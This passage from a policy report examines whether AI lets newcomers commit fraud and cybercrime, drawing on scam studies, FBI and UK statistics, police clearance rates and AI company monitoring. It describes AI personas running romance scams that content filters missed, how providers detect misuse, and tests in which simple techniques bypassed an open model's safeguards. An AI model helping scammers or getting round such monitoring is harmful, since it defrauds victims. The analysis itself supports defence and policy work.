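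The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped to improve, which it had begun mentioning two days earlier. Many people would be more willing to do a friend a favour than to try a game, whether a human or an AI was asking.

The study's setting also made it easy for participants to agree to the request. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study, and participants had agreed to chat with each for at least 15 minutes a day. Real victims can stop answering, and no university vouches for the stranger contacting them. Installing a free app is also a much smaller request than sending one's savings to an investment site. Finally, the human partners were beginners, while workers in scam compounds have months of practice.

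Other limits of the study may have led it to understate how well AI scams work. The participants were well educated and probably more used to technology than most victims, and the models are now well over a year old. Once they learned that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but some participants may have had suspicions all week and kept chatting because the study asked them to. A lonely person on a dating app might also keep chatting despite suspicions, though for different reasons.

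The trial makes it plausible that an AI can carry out the middle stage of the scam for a week about as well as a lightly trained person, but it doesn't establish that an AI is two and a half times as persuasive. Equal performance would be enough to change the economics of the scam, because the AI can have thousands of these conversations at once.

AI companies would find this use hard to spot, because the early messages are just friendly. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 computer-generated romance-baiting dialogues through three widely used content filters. One filter flagged 19% of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a joke for harassment. Another flagged none of them, though it caught nearly all of the tax scams in a comparison set.

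### A newcomer or a syndicate

Until recently, nobody could run this kind of fraud on a large scale without a building full of staff like those 260 people, and few would-be fraudsters can traffic people. If software does the talking, a newcomer can attempt it alone from home. Other parts are cheap too. A trafficking survivor had heard from a team leader that a copy of a fake investment site cost a little over $200, and social media profiles with identity documents cost $70 to $100. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of scam text messages, cites evidence that a company in the Philippines supplied web domains to hundreds of thousands of scam sites. A newcomer could rent domains from the same sort of supplier.

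AI also reduces how much a newcomer has to risk before he earns anything. Herley considers a scammer who spends $20 on each target and succeeds with one in a thousand. If he starts with $10,000, he has a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. At 20 cents per target, he would face the same odds with $100. Many more people can afford to lose $100, and those who lose it can try again next month.

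The argument that syndicates will keep an advantage over newcomers depends on the other 13% of their staff. Syndicates have specialists who know when to press a victim and when to let him withdraw a little money, cash to pay for those withdrawals, and launderers. A newcomer with an AI is in much the same position as a worker in the compound, who can win a victim's trust but never learns how to do the rest of the scam. One worker, whose account passed to another team once the relationship was stable, told the researchers, "I do not know how they cheat the money".

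Syndicates can use the same AI, and they have more to gain from it. They have playbooks that work, software teams to automate them and enough victims to test which messages work best. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but only for large campaigns. If syndicates flood dating apps with thousands of patient, attentive AI personas, newcomers will compete with them for the same lonely people.

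Whether AI helps newcomers or established syndicates more probably depends on the scam. The delivery-fee fraud suits a newcomer, since it takes a few messages, asks for $70 and ends when the victim pays through an ordinary app. He would still need marketplace accounts that survive moderation and payment accounts that don't lead back to him. At $70 a time, he would also need a lot of victims to make a living, any of whom might complain. In romance-baiting, the syndicates would probably gain more, because AI replaces the part of the business they already had plenty of, and they still control the parts that newcomers lack. Small groups might do well if they include someone who has worked on the final stage of the scam, but Gressel and colleagues don't report any such groups.

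None of this had replaced people on a large scale by 2025. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which recorded messages from live scammers, found that they wrote most between 14:00 and 18:00 and least in the early morning. That looks like people working shifts, although a scammer could program an AI to keep the same hours, as Gressel and colleagues did.

### What happens to the workers

Whether syndicates replace their workers with AI depends largely on cost, and the two options may already be close. Suppose a syndicate spends $600 a month to hold a worker who keeps up 30 conversations, or $20 per conversation. In Squire's experiment, AI cost roughly half a cent per exchange. A conversation with 100 exchanges a day would therefore cost about $15 a month. The real figure would be higher, because the AI has to process a long history before each reply. The worker's costs are invented, but they show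 how insiders could be right that forced labour was cheaper in 2024 and 2025, and how a further fall in AI prices could reverse that.

If it does, syndicates will have less reason to traffic people into this work, which would be a benefit even if fraud grew. Gressel and colleagues expect police pressure to give syndicates another reason to replace people with software, since police can't find software by raiding a compound.

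Workers in scam compounds could be worse off during the transition to AI than before or after it. While people are still cheaper than full automation, AI makes each worker more valuable, because one worker can handle more victims in more languages. Some compounds were already testing this. A syndicate that earns more per worker may want more workers, or may just raise quotas.

People already in the compounds might not go free when their labour lost its value, because syndicates also make money by selling workers their release. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar. Gressel and colleagues call on governments to treat these workers as victims and give them legal immunity. That would also help investigators, since most of the insiders who described the compounds to the researchers had once written the scam messages themselves.

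## What fraud statistics can and cannot show

National crime figures show that fraud is rising, but they contain very little information about who commits it. They count complaints, victims and losses, so if AI makes fraud cheaper, the same total could come from many new offenders or from a few busier ones.

### The FBI's first count of AI

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, up 26% from 2024. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time and found 22,364 complaints that mentioned it (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 overall.

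About $632 million of the AI losses came from investment fraud, which is expensive with or without AI, so these figures don't prove that AI makes scams nearly twice as costly.

| | Complaints mentioning AI | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are investment fraud | 19.5% | 7.2% |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |
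| Average loss, all types | $39,900 | $20,700 |

Suppose the AI complaints had the same mix of crimes but only the ordinary loss for each type. Their average would be

0.195 × $118,500 + 0.805 × $13,100 ≈ $33,600

The mix of crimes therefore explains about two-thirds of the gap. These figures are approximate, because the FBI's tables give a type of crime for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints. Leaving complaints without a type out of both groups raises the share explained to about 70%.

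Investment victims who mentioned AI still lost 22% more on average than investment victims in general. AI may have made those scams more convincing, but a dozen people who each lost $10 million would be enough to produce the difference. People who lose large sums may also spend longer working out what happened and write a more detailed complaint, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading robot" would therefore count, even if the scammer never used AI. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress from the US consumer protection agency, describes cases over such schemes, brought against companies that made false claims about how much money their AI products could earn for customers.

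### When victims notice AI

Victims mention AI far more often in some crimes than in others:

| Type of crime | Complaints | Mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | 16 | 0.4% |
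| Phishing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

The crimes at the top often involve something the victim can see, such as a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to trick a company into paying him, and a well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. A company hit by ransomware sees the locked files and the demand for money, but not the tools the attacker used, so the 0.4% for ransomware is not evidence that ransomware gangs rarely use AI.

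The true number of frauds involving AI is probably much higher than 22,364. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds routinely use ChatGPT. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, and the FBI attributes most of these scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia. If workers used chatbots in the scams behind even half of those losses, AI-related losses from this type of fraud alone would be $3.6 billion, four times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses across all crimes.

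Victims also suspect AI when none was used. Listeners in the scam-call test by Bhatti and colleagues often made this mistake. People who have read a lot about deepfakes may be especially likely to suspect one.

Rising counts of fraud involving AI are hard to interpret. The City of London Police (2026), the UK's lead force on fraud, say reports in which victims identified AI rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26, and losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Criminals probably did use AI more, but the count may also have risen because victims had heard more about AI and because the police replaced their reporting system during the second year.

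The British count is also surprisingly small. Victims reported about 349,000 frauds directly to the police system in the year to June 2026, so AI featured in roughly 0.3% of those reports, compared with 2.2% in the United States. Criminals have access to much the same AI in both countries, so the eightfold difference probably has more to do with how each agency asks about AI and labels the answers.

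SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a news article about the American figures, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable if the figure is meant to count losses in which a criminal used AI at some point. It is not reasonable for losses that AI caused, because a scammer who translated his messages with ChatGPT might have taken just as much with an older translation program.

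### Frauds that nobody reports

The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026). Allowing for unreported fraud, the agency estimates that they may have lost as much as $195.9 billion.

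When so few victims complain, a small change in the share who do can look like a large rise in crime. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026), and 17% more in 2025. If the share of victims who complain had risen from 4.8% to 5.6%, complaints would have increased by that much without any increase in fraud.

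Some of the FBI's figures are hard to explain without a change in reporting or classification. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while those from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 to 48,064. Even if scammers targeted older people more, that probably wouldn't account for such a large increase.

Scaling up reported losses to account for unreported crime doesn't show how much fraud involves AI. The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share stays at about 4.3%. That share is accurate only if victims of AI scams are as likely as other victims to report the crime, and if they recognize that AI was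 involved.

A few large losses also dominate the totals. About one in ten people who complained to the FBI about a crime involving cryptocurrency had lost more than $100,000. One person who loses $1 million adds as much to the total as more than 14,000 victims of the $70 delivery-fee scam that Squire simulated. Beginners seem most likely to start with small frauds of that kind, so many of them could be at work without much effect on national losses.

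Complaint counts are better than losses for detecting beginners. Complaints to the FBI about undelivered goods or unpaid sellers rose 14% in 2025, slightly less than complaints overall, and were only 12% above their 2023 level. These figures show no sign of a surge of beginners, though many people wouldn't bother to report a $70 loss.

### Household surveys and bank records

Surveys avoid the reporting problem by asking a sample of the public what happened to them. The Crime Survey for England and Wales does this face to face. Using the survey's latest results, the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) estimates that there were 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026, up 11% from the year before and 34% from the year to March 2017.

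The rise came mainly from bank and credit account fraud, which grew 13% to 2.8 million incidents. This usually involves obtaining or using another person's card or account details. Other frauds, which include romance and investment scams, rose only from about 1.6 million to 1.7 million. If conversational AI were already drawing many new scammers into fraud, these other frauds would probably have risen more.

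The timing also fits poorly with a simple AI explanation. The ONS had earlier estimated 3.2 million fraud incidents in the year to March 2024, slightly below the 2017 level, even though ChatGPT had been available for most of the period the survey covered. Fraud then rose 31% in a year. Criminals may have taken time to adopt AI, but the survey can't show whether that or something else caused the rise.

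Computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, rose 23% to 817,000 incidents but was still 54% below its 2017 level. A separate survey found that 19% of businesses had been victims of cybercrime in the past year, about the same as before. These figures are too early to show the effect of AI agents, because the household interviews covered crimes from July 2024 to May 2026, mostly before the agents that RAND tested were available.

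The survey also provides a check on police records. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, sent the police 79% more fraud reports in the year to June 2026, mainly because more of its members took part. Those reports alone would have greatly overstated the rise in fraud, which the survey put at 11%.

Banks' own figures are more consistent. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* counts 4.06 million cases in 2025, up 11%, and losses of £1.28 billion, up 4%. A case is a defrauded card or account, so one victim can be counted several times.

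| Source | What it counts | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2025 | Complaints about online crime | 1.0 million (+17%) | $20.9 billion (+26%) |
| FTC, 2025 | Fraud reports from the public and partner agencies | 3.0 million (+15%) | $15.9 billion (+27%) |
| Crime Survey, year to June 2026 | Frauds described in household interviews | 4.5 million (+11%) | – |
| UK Finance, 2025 | Confirmed cases at banks | 4.1 million (+11%) | £1.28 billion (+4%) |

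The two American sources agree partly because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. They don't confirm each other independently.

The British bank figures also show which scams are growing. Losses from payments that victims made themselves rose 19%, while losses from payments they had not authorised fell 5%. Victims lost a record £221.5 million to investment scams. The number of investment cases rose 26% and losses rose 40%, according to a UK Finance press release (2026), so the average loss per case grew too. But victims often take months or years to realise that an investment was fake, and UK Finance counts the loss when the bank confirms the fraud, so many of the cases counted in 2025 began before that year.

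Losses have fallen for other scams that AI should make easier through cloned voices and polished emails. Losses to criminals posing as the victim's bank or the police were the lowest since 2020, and losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive were the lowest since 2021. Banks have probably offset the advantage AI gives these criminals by checking whether the name on an account matches the person the customer means to pay. That check does little against investment fraud, where the victim intends to pay the scammer.

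More recent data on false identities are equally ambiguous. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, filed a record 220,000 cases in the first half of the year, but that false-identity cases fell 35%. AI makes it easier to invent a person and fake their documents, but the fall may mean that criminals tried this less or that companies failed to spot the better fakes.

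### Other reasons for the rise

UK Finance said AI created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). Loss figures can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the offenders were new. Losses could also have risen for several other reasons.

Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT was released. They multiplied by about 2.5 in those two years and by about 2.0 in the next three, so there is no visible acceleration for AI to explain, although growth might have slowed further without AI.

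More than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which lets victims send large sums abroad in payments that banks can't reverse. Cryptocurrency helps explain why losses are so high, but not why they rose in 2025, since losses involving it grew 22% while all other losses grew about 31%.

Cryptocurrency investment fraud accounted for about a third of the increase in reported losses. If the FBI is right that syndicates commit most of this fraud, much of the growth came from established criminals. Syndicates can add people to the fraud business without AI by trafficking more workers into scam compounds.

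The size of the losses doesn't show who committed the fraud. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose 52% in 2025, while the average loss fell from about $137,100 to $118,500. The average might have fallen because less skilled newcomers took less from each victim, because syndicates reached people with less money, or because victims realised sooner. The FBI itself contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud that year, 78% of whom didn't know it was a scam.

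More complaints account for most of the rise in losses reported to the FBI, since the average loss grew only 7%. Some of those complaints may come from people who would once have kept quiet. But the British survey, which doesn't rely on complaints, also found more fraud, so better reporting is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

Fraud may have risen partly because people make more online payments. British payment firms think fraud involving one type of bank payment has grown roughly in line with the number of payments, according to Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026). Card fraud shows a similar pattern. Cases reached a record in 2025, but losses per pound spent on cards were the lowest in at least ten years.

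National policy also seems to matter a great deal. Between 2021 and 2025, losses reported to the FBI tripled, while losses recorded by UK banks fell slightly, from £1.31 billion to £1.28 billion. The two sources count different things, but AI alone seems unlikely to have had such different effects in two countries where victims speak the same language. British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised payment scams since October 2024, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious transfers. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) summarises an independent review that found Britain's policies on these scams had reduced losses.

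### Data that would reveal new offenders

To find new offenders, statisticians would have to count offenders. Four measures would help:

| Measure | If unskilled people enter | If existing offenders do more |
|---|---|---|
| First-time offenders among those charged | Share rises | Little change |
| Age and training | More people with no technical background | Little change |
| Working alone or in a group | More people working alone | Groups may shrink as software replaces staff |
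| Gains per offender | Average falls | Average rises |

None of these measures is reliable alone. A first-time defendant may have offended for years without being caught. More people working alone could mean that beginners have arrived or that experienced criminals no longer need partners. Gains could fall for all offenders if more criminals compete for the same victims.

Data on defendants' criminal records and technical training would tell us more if they were combined. If AI supplies missing skill, courts should see more first-time defendants with no technical training, whereas if layoffs push programmers into crime, those defendants should already have it. Police could also record whether a suspect used AI and what they asked it to do, since chat logs on a seized computer may show how much the suspect understood.

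Prosecutors would need to separate people who are new to crime from people who are only new to fraud. UK Finance describes two cases in which police pursued people and gangs with a history of serious violence who now face fraud charges. They might look like newcomers in fraud statistics, but they were already criminals. UK Finance does not suggest that AI prompted their move into fraud.

Data on how much each offender gains would reveal an influx of beginners that barely changes total losses. Suppose 100 fraudsters take $100,000 each, and 100 beginners then join them and take $5,000 each. Total losses rise by only 5%, but the number of offenders doubles and the average gain falls by almost half.

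The FBI publishes far more about victims than about offenders. Its tables for Alabama list 534 victims of investment fraud and 128 "subjects", apparently the people suspected of it. They also list 57 subjects in AI-related cases. The tables divide victims into six age groups but give no subject's age, criminal record or training.

The Netherlands publishes some of the information needed, including cybercrime suspects' ages and research on their jobs and studies. Denmark's registers could show how many people charged with fraud had no earlier charges.

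Small numbers could still be a problem for hacking. Weulen Kranenbarg and colleagues studied Dutch cybercrime suspects, who numbered only about 73 a year. If the share with no earlier record rose from 40% one year to 50% the next, the margin of error on the change would be about 16 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Researchers would have to combine several years or countries, or look first at fraud, which is likely to have many more suspects.

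## How AI changes the chance of being caught

Premise 6 is that police and defenders will not offset whatever AI adds to offenders' abilities. The police start from a weak position, since in England and Wales they charge someone for fewer than one in 200 recorded frauds and about one in 900 recorded computer offences. AI removes some clues that lead to offenders but creates new ones, because AI companies keep records of what their customers ask for.

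### How many cases end in a charge

A clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes for which police identify or charge a suspect. It matters a great deal which of the two a country counts. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* has figures for both in the year to March 2025:

| | Fraud | Computer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Offences recorded | 1,225,778 | 55,576 |
| Sent to a police force to investigate | 50,715 (4.1%) | 2,202 (4.0%) |
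| Closed with a suspect identified | about 25,700 (2.1%) | about 1,040 (1.9%) |
| Closed with a charge | 5,530 (0.45%) | 61 (0.11%) |

The third row includes charges, cautions and other penalties, as well as cases where the police had a suspect but did not prosecute. For crimes such as theft, robbery and violence, 6.3% of recorded offences led to a charge that year, 14 times the rate for fraud. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) puts the charge rate for these crimes at 7.3% a year later, but it leaves out fraud and computer misuse while the police move to a new reporting system.

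The fraud rate is approximate. The Home Office counts a charge in the year the case closes, even if the fraud happened earlier. Some agencies that lead fraud investigations don't have to report the results, so a few prosecutions are missing. But most frauds never enter the records. The ONS survey estimated that there were 4.2 million frauds that year, about 760 for every charge.

The clearance rate for hacking is 22.8% in South Korea and 1.9% in England and Wales. But South Korea recorded only about 3,500 hacking cases a year, and its rate may be higher because its police record fewer of the minor cases that nobody could solve.

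These rates are all per crime, so an offender who commits many crimes faces a higher risk. If each fraud carried a separate 0.45% chance of a charge, someone who committed 100 frauds would have a 36% chance of facing at least one charge. The real figure is probably lower, because the police group offences that seem to have the same suspect. A single file can contain hundreds of offences, so the 5,530 charged frauds involve fewer than 5,530 fraudsters.

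The Home Office says that fraudsters often work in gangs and from abroad, and that anonymous online crimes leave little physical evidence such as CCTV footage. A central bureau also screens out reports without a promising lead before they reach local police forces.

Investigations of fraud and computer misuse fail at different points. The police closed about 18,500 fraud cases in which they had a suspect but too little evidence or a victim unwilling to support a prosecution, more than three times the number that ended in a charge. In computer misuse, they found no suspect in 68% of closed cases.

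### Clues that lead to a suspect

Most investigations start with a report from a victim. An offender with an AI agent can attack more people, any of whom may go to the police. Someone who breaks into 16 times as many organisations keeps the same yearly risk of arrest only if AI cuts the risk from each break-in to a sixteenth of what it was. But many victims lose too little to bother reporting it. According to the ONS, victims lost less than £250 in 70% of the frauds in which they lost money. A beginner who takes small sums from many people could therefore do considerable harm without many of them reporting it.

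AI probably reduces evidence from accomplices more than any other kind, because an AI agent that writes the software and the messages could make several accomplices unnecessary. Police can arrest and question an accomplice, as they did in the South Korean case, and some accomplices quarrel with the leader or talk to friends. Suppose each accomplice has an independent 10% chance of exposing the group in a given year. A leader with six accomplices then has a 47% chance of being exposed by at least one of them, and a leader with two has a 19% chance.

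AI changes payment trails the least. Stolen money has to arrive somewhere, and banks know who holds their accounts. A fraudster who uses AI to find three times as many victims also receives three times as many payments, and each one leaves a record. Crimes that bring in no money, such as sabotage and harassment, never left this evidence.

Investigators also connect crimes through recurring details, such as a phone number, a bank account, a piece of code or a habit of misspelling the same word. AI makes writing style less useful for this, because thousands of people now send messages in the same correct, characterless prose. Shared tools cause a similar problem. The suspected leader of the South Korean ring and the unidentified attacker on Korean banks both used ARTEX, so finding traces of that program on a network doesn't narrow the search much. But a weakness in a shared tool can give away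 its users, as Cairn's exposed control panels did.

#### What people disclose on forums

Offenders often write about their crimes. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) examined a leaked copy of Nulled, a hacking forum, covering January 2015 to May 2016. It used a language model to sort the opening posts of about 121,000 discussions. A quarter of the posts involved crime, for example by offering stolen accounts. Another 41% were "grey", meaning they might help someone commit a crime but did not clearly break the law. About a third of the people who started discussions disclosed crime at least once, and most of those worked up to it gradually.

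The study defined "crime" broadly. It included a post by someone who had the source code for a remote spying program but didn't know how to turn it into a working program, and who may never have attacked anybody. The data are also more than ten years old, and forum members may have become more careful since.

That beginner could now ask a chatbot instead, leaving no public post for the police to find. AI is less likely to stop people boasting, because someone who wants other hackers to admire him won't get that from a chatbot.

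#### Customer records and beginners' mistakes

The police have also identified offenders from the customer records of criminal services such as LabHost. If offenders rent from AI companies instead, fewer of their names will be in those records and more will be in the records of lawful businesses.

Beginners may give themselves away more often than experts. An unskilled person can use a strong tool to break into a network without knowing what evidence the attack leaves behind. An agent can also stray beyond its intended targets, as agents did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. In a real crime, each unintended target is one more party that might report it. But nobody has measured how often beginners with AI get caught, and studies of whether some kinds of offenders are caught more often than others mostly concern teenagers who committed ordinary offences.

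### What AI companies can see

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can monitor how people use it. This is how Anthropic found the ransomware seller. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists monitoring, classifiers (software that sorts harmful requests from harmless ones) and bans as measures that depend on the developer hosting the model.

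OpenAI has found scammers in the same way. In August 2026 it banned accounts belonging to a group in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. The group had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and scams in which it posed as the police.

A single message from a scam group can look innocent, which is why the content filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did so badly at detecting romance-baiting. An account's messages are more revealing when read together, because few honest customers write as a lonely widow, an investment adviser and a police officer in the same week.

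OpenAI's October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, is about propaganda rather than crime for profit, but it gives an idea of how much an AI company can learn about its users. OpenAI had closed two groups of accounts, one in Russia and one in Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for a superior. In most cases OpenAI never saw the group produce propaganda, but the reports described a fake research centre that the group appears to have run through an invented persona. Fraud rings also keep records, and an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up the weekly figures may reveal more about the ring than one who asks it for a scam message.

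OpenAI said it had shared information about both groups with the relevant authorities. But foreign influence operations are a special case, and a company might ban an ordinary fraudster without reporting him. Reporting takes more staff time than banning, and a mistaken report could lead the police to investigate an innocent customer.

Mistakes would be common without human review, because offenders are a small share of users. Suppose a company has 100 million users, of whom 10,000 are fraudsters. Its software flags 90% of the fraudsters and 0.1% of everybody else. That gives 9,000 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones, so about 8% of flagged users are fraudsters. The company could demand stronger evidence before it acts, but then it would miss more offenders.

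A banned user can try another company, and the police may never learn that he exists. Even if the company that banned him reports him, he may be hard to arrest because no victim has complained or because he lives abroad.

Like refusals, company monitoring of hosted models should affect beginners more than existing offenders, because beginners depend on the AI for more of the crime. Monitoring therefore partly offsets the advantage that AI gives beginners.

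### Models that leave no company records

Open-weight models remove most of this protection, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw private copies. The remaining protection is that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and several groups estimated the size of that gap in 2026:

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed models at the same level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
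| AISI's short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks, July | GLM-5.2 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI's new simulated networks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | June 2026 | About 5 months |

The gap between open and closed models has narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. AISI considers the short tasks better evidence than the simulated networks because it has many more of the tasks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also rated GLM-5.2 as equal to a closed model from February. The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average gap in general ability at four months, so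 open models seem to lag somewhat more in hacking than in other work.

The newest result, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The two models did about equally well on three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, though neither completed the hardest. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. Even with a constant gap, the best freely available model keeps getting better at hacking.

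Most criminals don't need the best model. RAND's agent solved every challenge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, although it did worse on AISI's simulated networks. By June 2026, a person using GLM-5.2 could probably have carried out many of the same attacks without any AI company watching.

Some of these models are too large to run on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has nearly three trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Someone who rents computers powerful enough to run it leaves records with their owner. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models within a year or less. That suggests a beginner who wants to run everything at home is about a year behind the leading models, rather than four to seven months.

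#### Removing attack material from training

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro for download, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice tasks but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release.

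The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability modestly. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the filtering, so the failure rate doubled. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so ordinary progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, and an offender could use that instead.

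Filtering probably has so little effect because hacking draws heavily on programming. A model that can find a fault in a large program to repair it has most of the skills needed to exploit it. Removing those skills too would make the model useless to the programmers it is meant for.

### Whether the police can keep up

Police can't investigate more cases just because more are reported, and police staffing has grown more slowly than online crime. *Cyber crime surges faster than police staffing in England* (Knowles, 2026) reports an analysis by the law firm Forbes Solicitors, which found that recorded fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales rose 88% in five years, while the number of staff who deal with cyber and economic crime rose 31%. There were 448 offences per staff member last year, or about two for every working day, up from 311 in 2020. Part of the rise may reflect better recording,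 and most of these offences never reach an investigator.

The effect on offenders depends on where the extra crime comes from. Suppose 100 offenders commit ten crimes each, and the police can solve 20 crimes a year:

- If 100 newcomers join and also commit ten crimes each, the police still solve 20. The average per offender falls from 0.2 solved crimes to 0.1, so everyone is safer.
- If the original 100 commit 20 crimes each instead, the average stays at 0.2. Each crime is half as risky, but each offender takes the risk twice as often.

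When more people start offending, each is less likely to be caught, because the police must divide their attention among them. Existing offenders who commit more crimes gain no such protection and may be at greater risk, because the police can link their crimes and give priority to a long series. A beginner who commits one small fraud is the least likely to interest an investigator.

Even so, AI can't reduce the risk of a fraud charge by much, because the risk is already so low. Halving it would lower it from about one in 220 recorded frauds to one in 440, which probably wouldn't sway someone deterred by the current risk. Premise 6 holds even if AI doesn't make the police less effective, because they already solve few of these crimes and can't expand quickly when the number grows.

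British researchers reached a similar view of police readiness before AI agents became common. *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that criminal use of AI was at an early stage but accelerating, especially in financial crime, phishing and romance scams. *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*, Lancaster University's announcement of the report, says the police lack the tools to respond effectively. The report's main proposal, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), was a taskforce inside the National Crime Agency to coordinate the national response. The agency's own 2025 assessment listed AI among the trends that let offenders do more and strain police capacity.

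Ardi Janjeva, who co-wrote the report, called for "combatting AI with AI" in ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats*. The Nulled study, two of whose six authors work for the Dutch police, also tests one way police could use AI. The model agreed with human researchers on 83 of 100 posts. At that rate it would mislabel about 20,000 of the forum's 121,000 opening posts. That error rate is tolerable for deciding what an officer should read first but much too high for accusing anyone.

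AI would probably help the police more with fraud than with hacking. In thousands of fraud cases, they already have a suspect and need to assemble the evidence, much of it messages and bank records that software can sort. Seoul police used generative AI for that kind of work in the South Korean case. Most hacking cases have no suspect, and if the attacker lives in a country that won't arrest him, better analysis may do no more than identify him.

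### Which responses act on which limit

Since arrests are rare, much depends on measures that make the crime harder, less profitable or less attractive. They act on different parts of an offender's capability, or on his motive:

| Response | What it limits | Whom it affects most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to models | Technical skill | Beginners | Open-weight models catch up within months |
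| Payment checks and action against money mules | Cash-out | Anyone who steals money | Does little about crimes that bring in no money |
| Patching | Easy targets | Anyone who breaks into networks | Attackers can move before users install the fix |
| Diverting young offenders | Motive | Beginners | Known effects are short |

Restricting access to a model gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before criminals had anything similar. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had similar abilities. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past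 GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past Claude's. Anthropic sells a competing product and so has an interest in that comparison, but AISI also found that the safeguards of the open models it tested offered little resistance.

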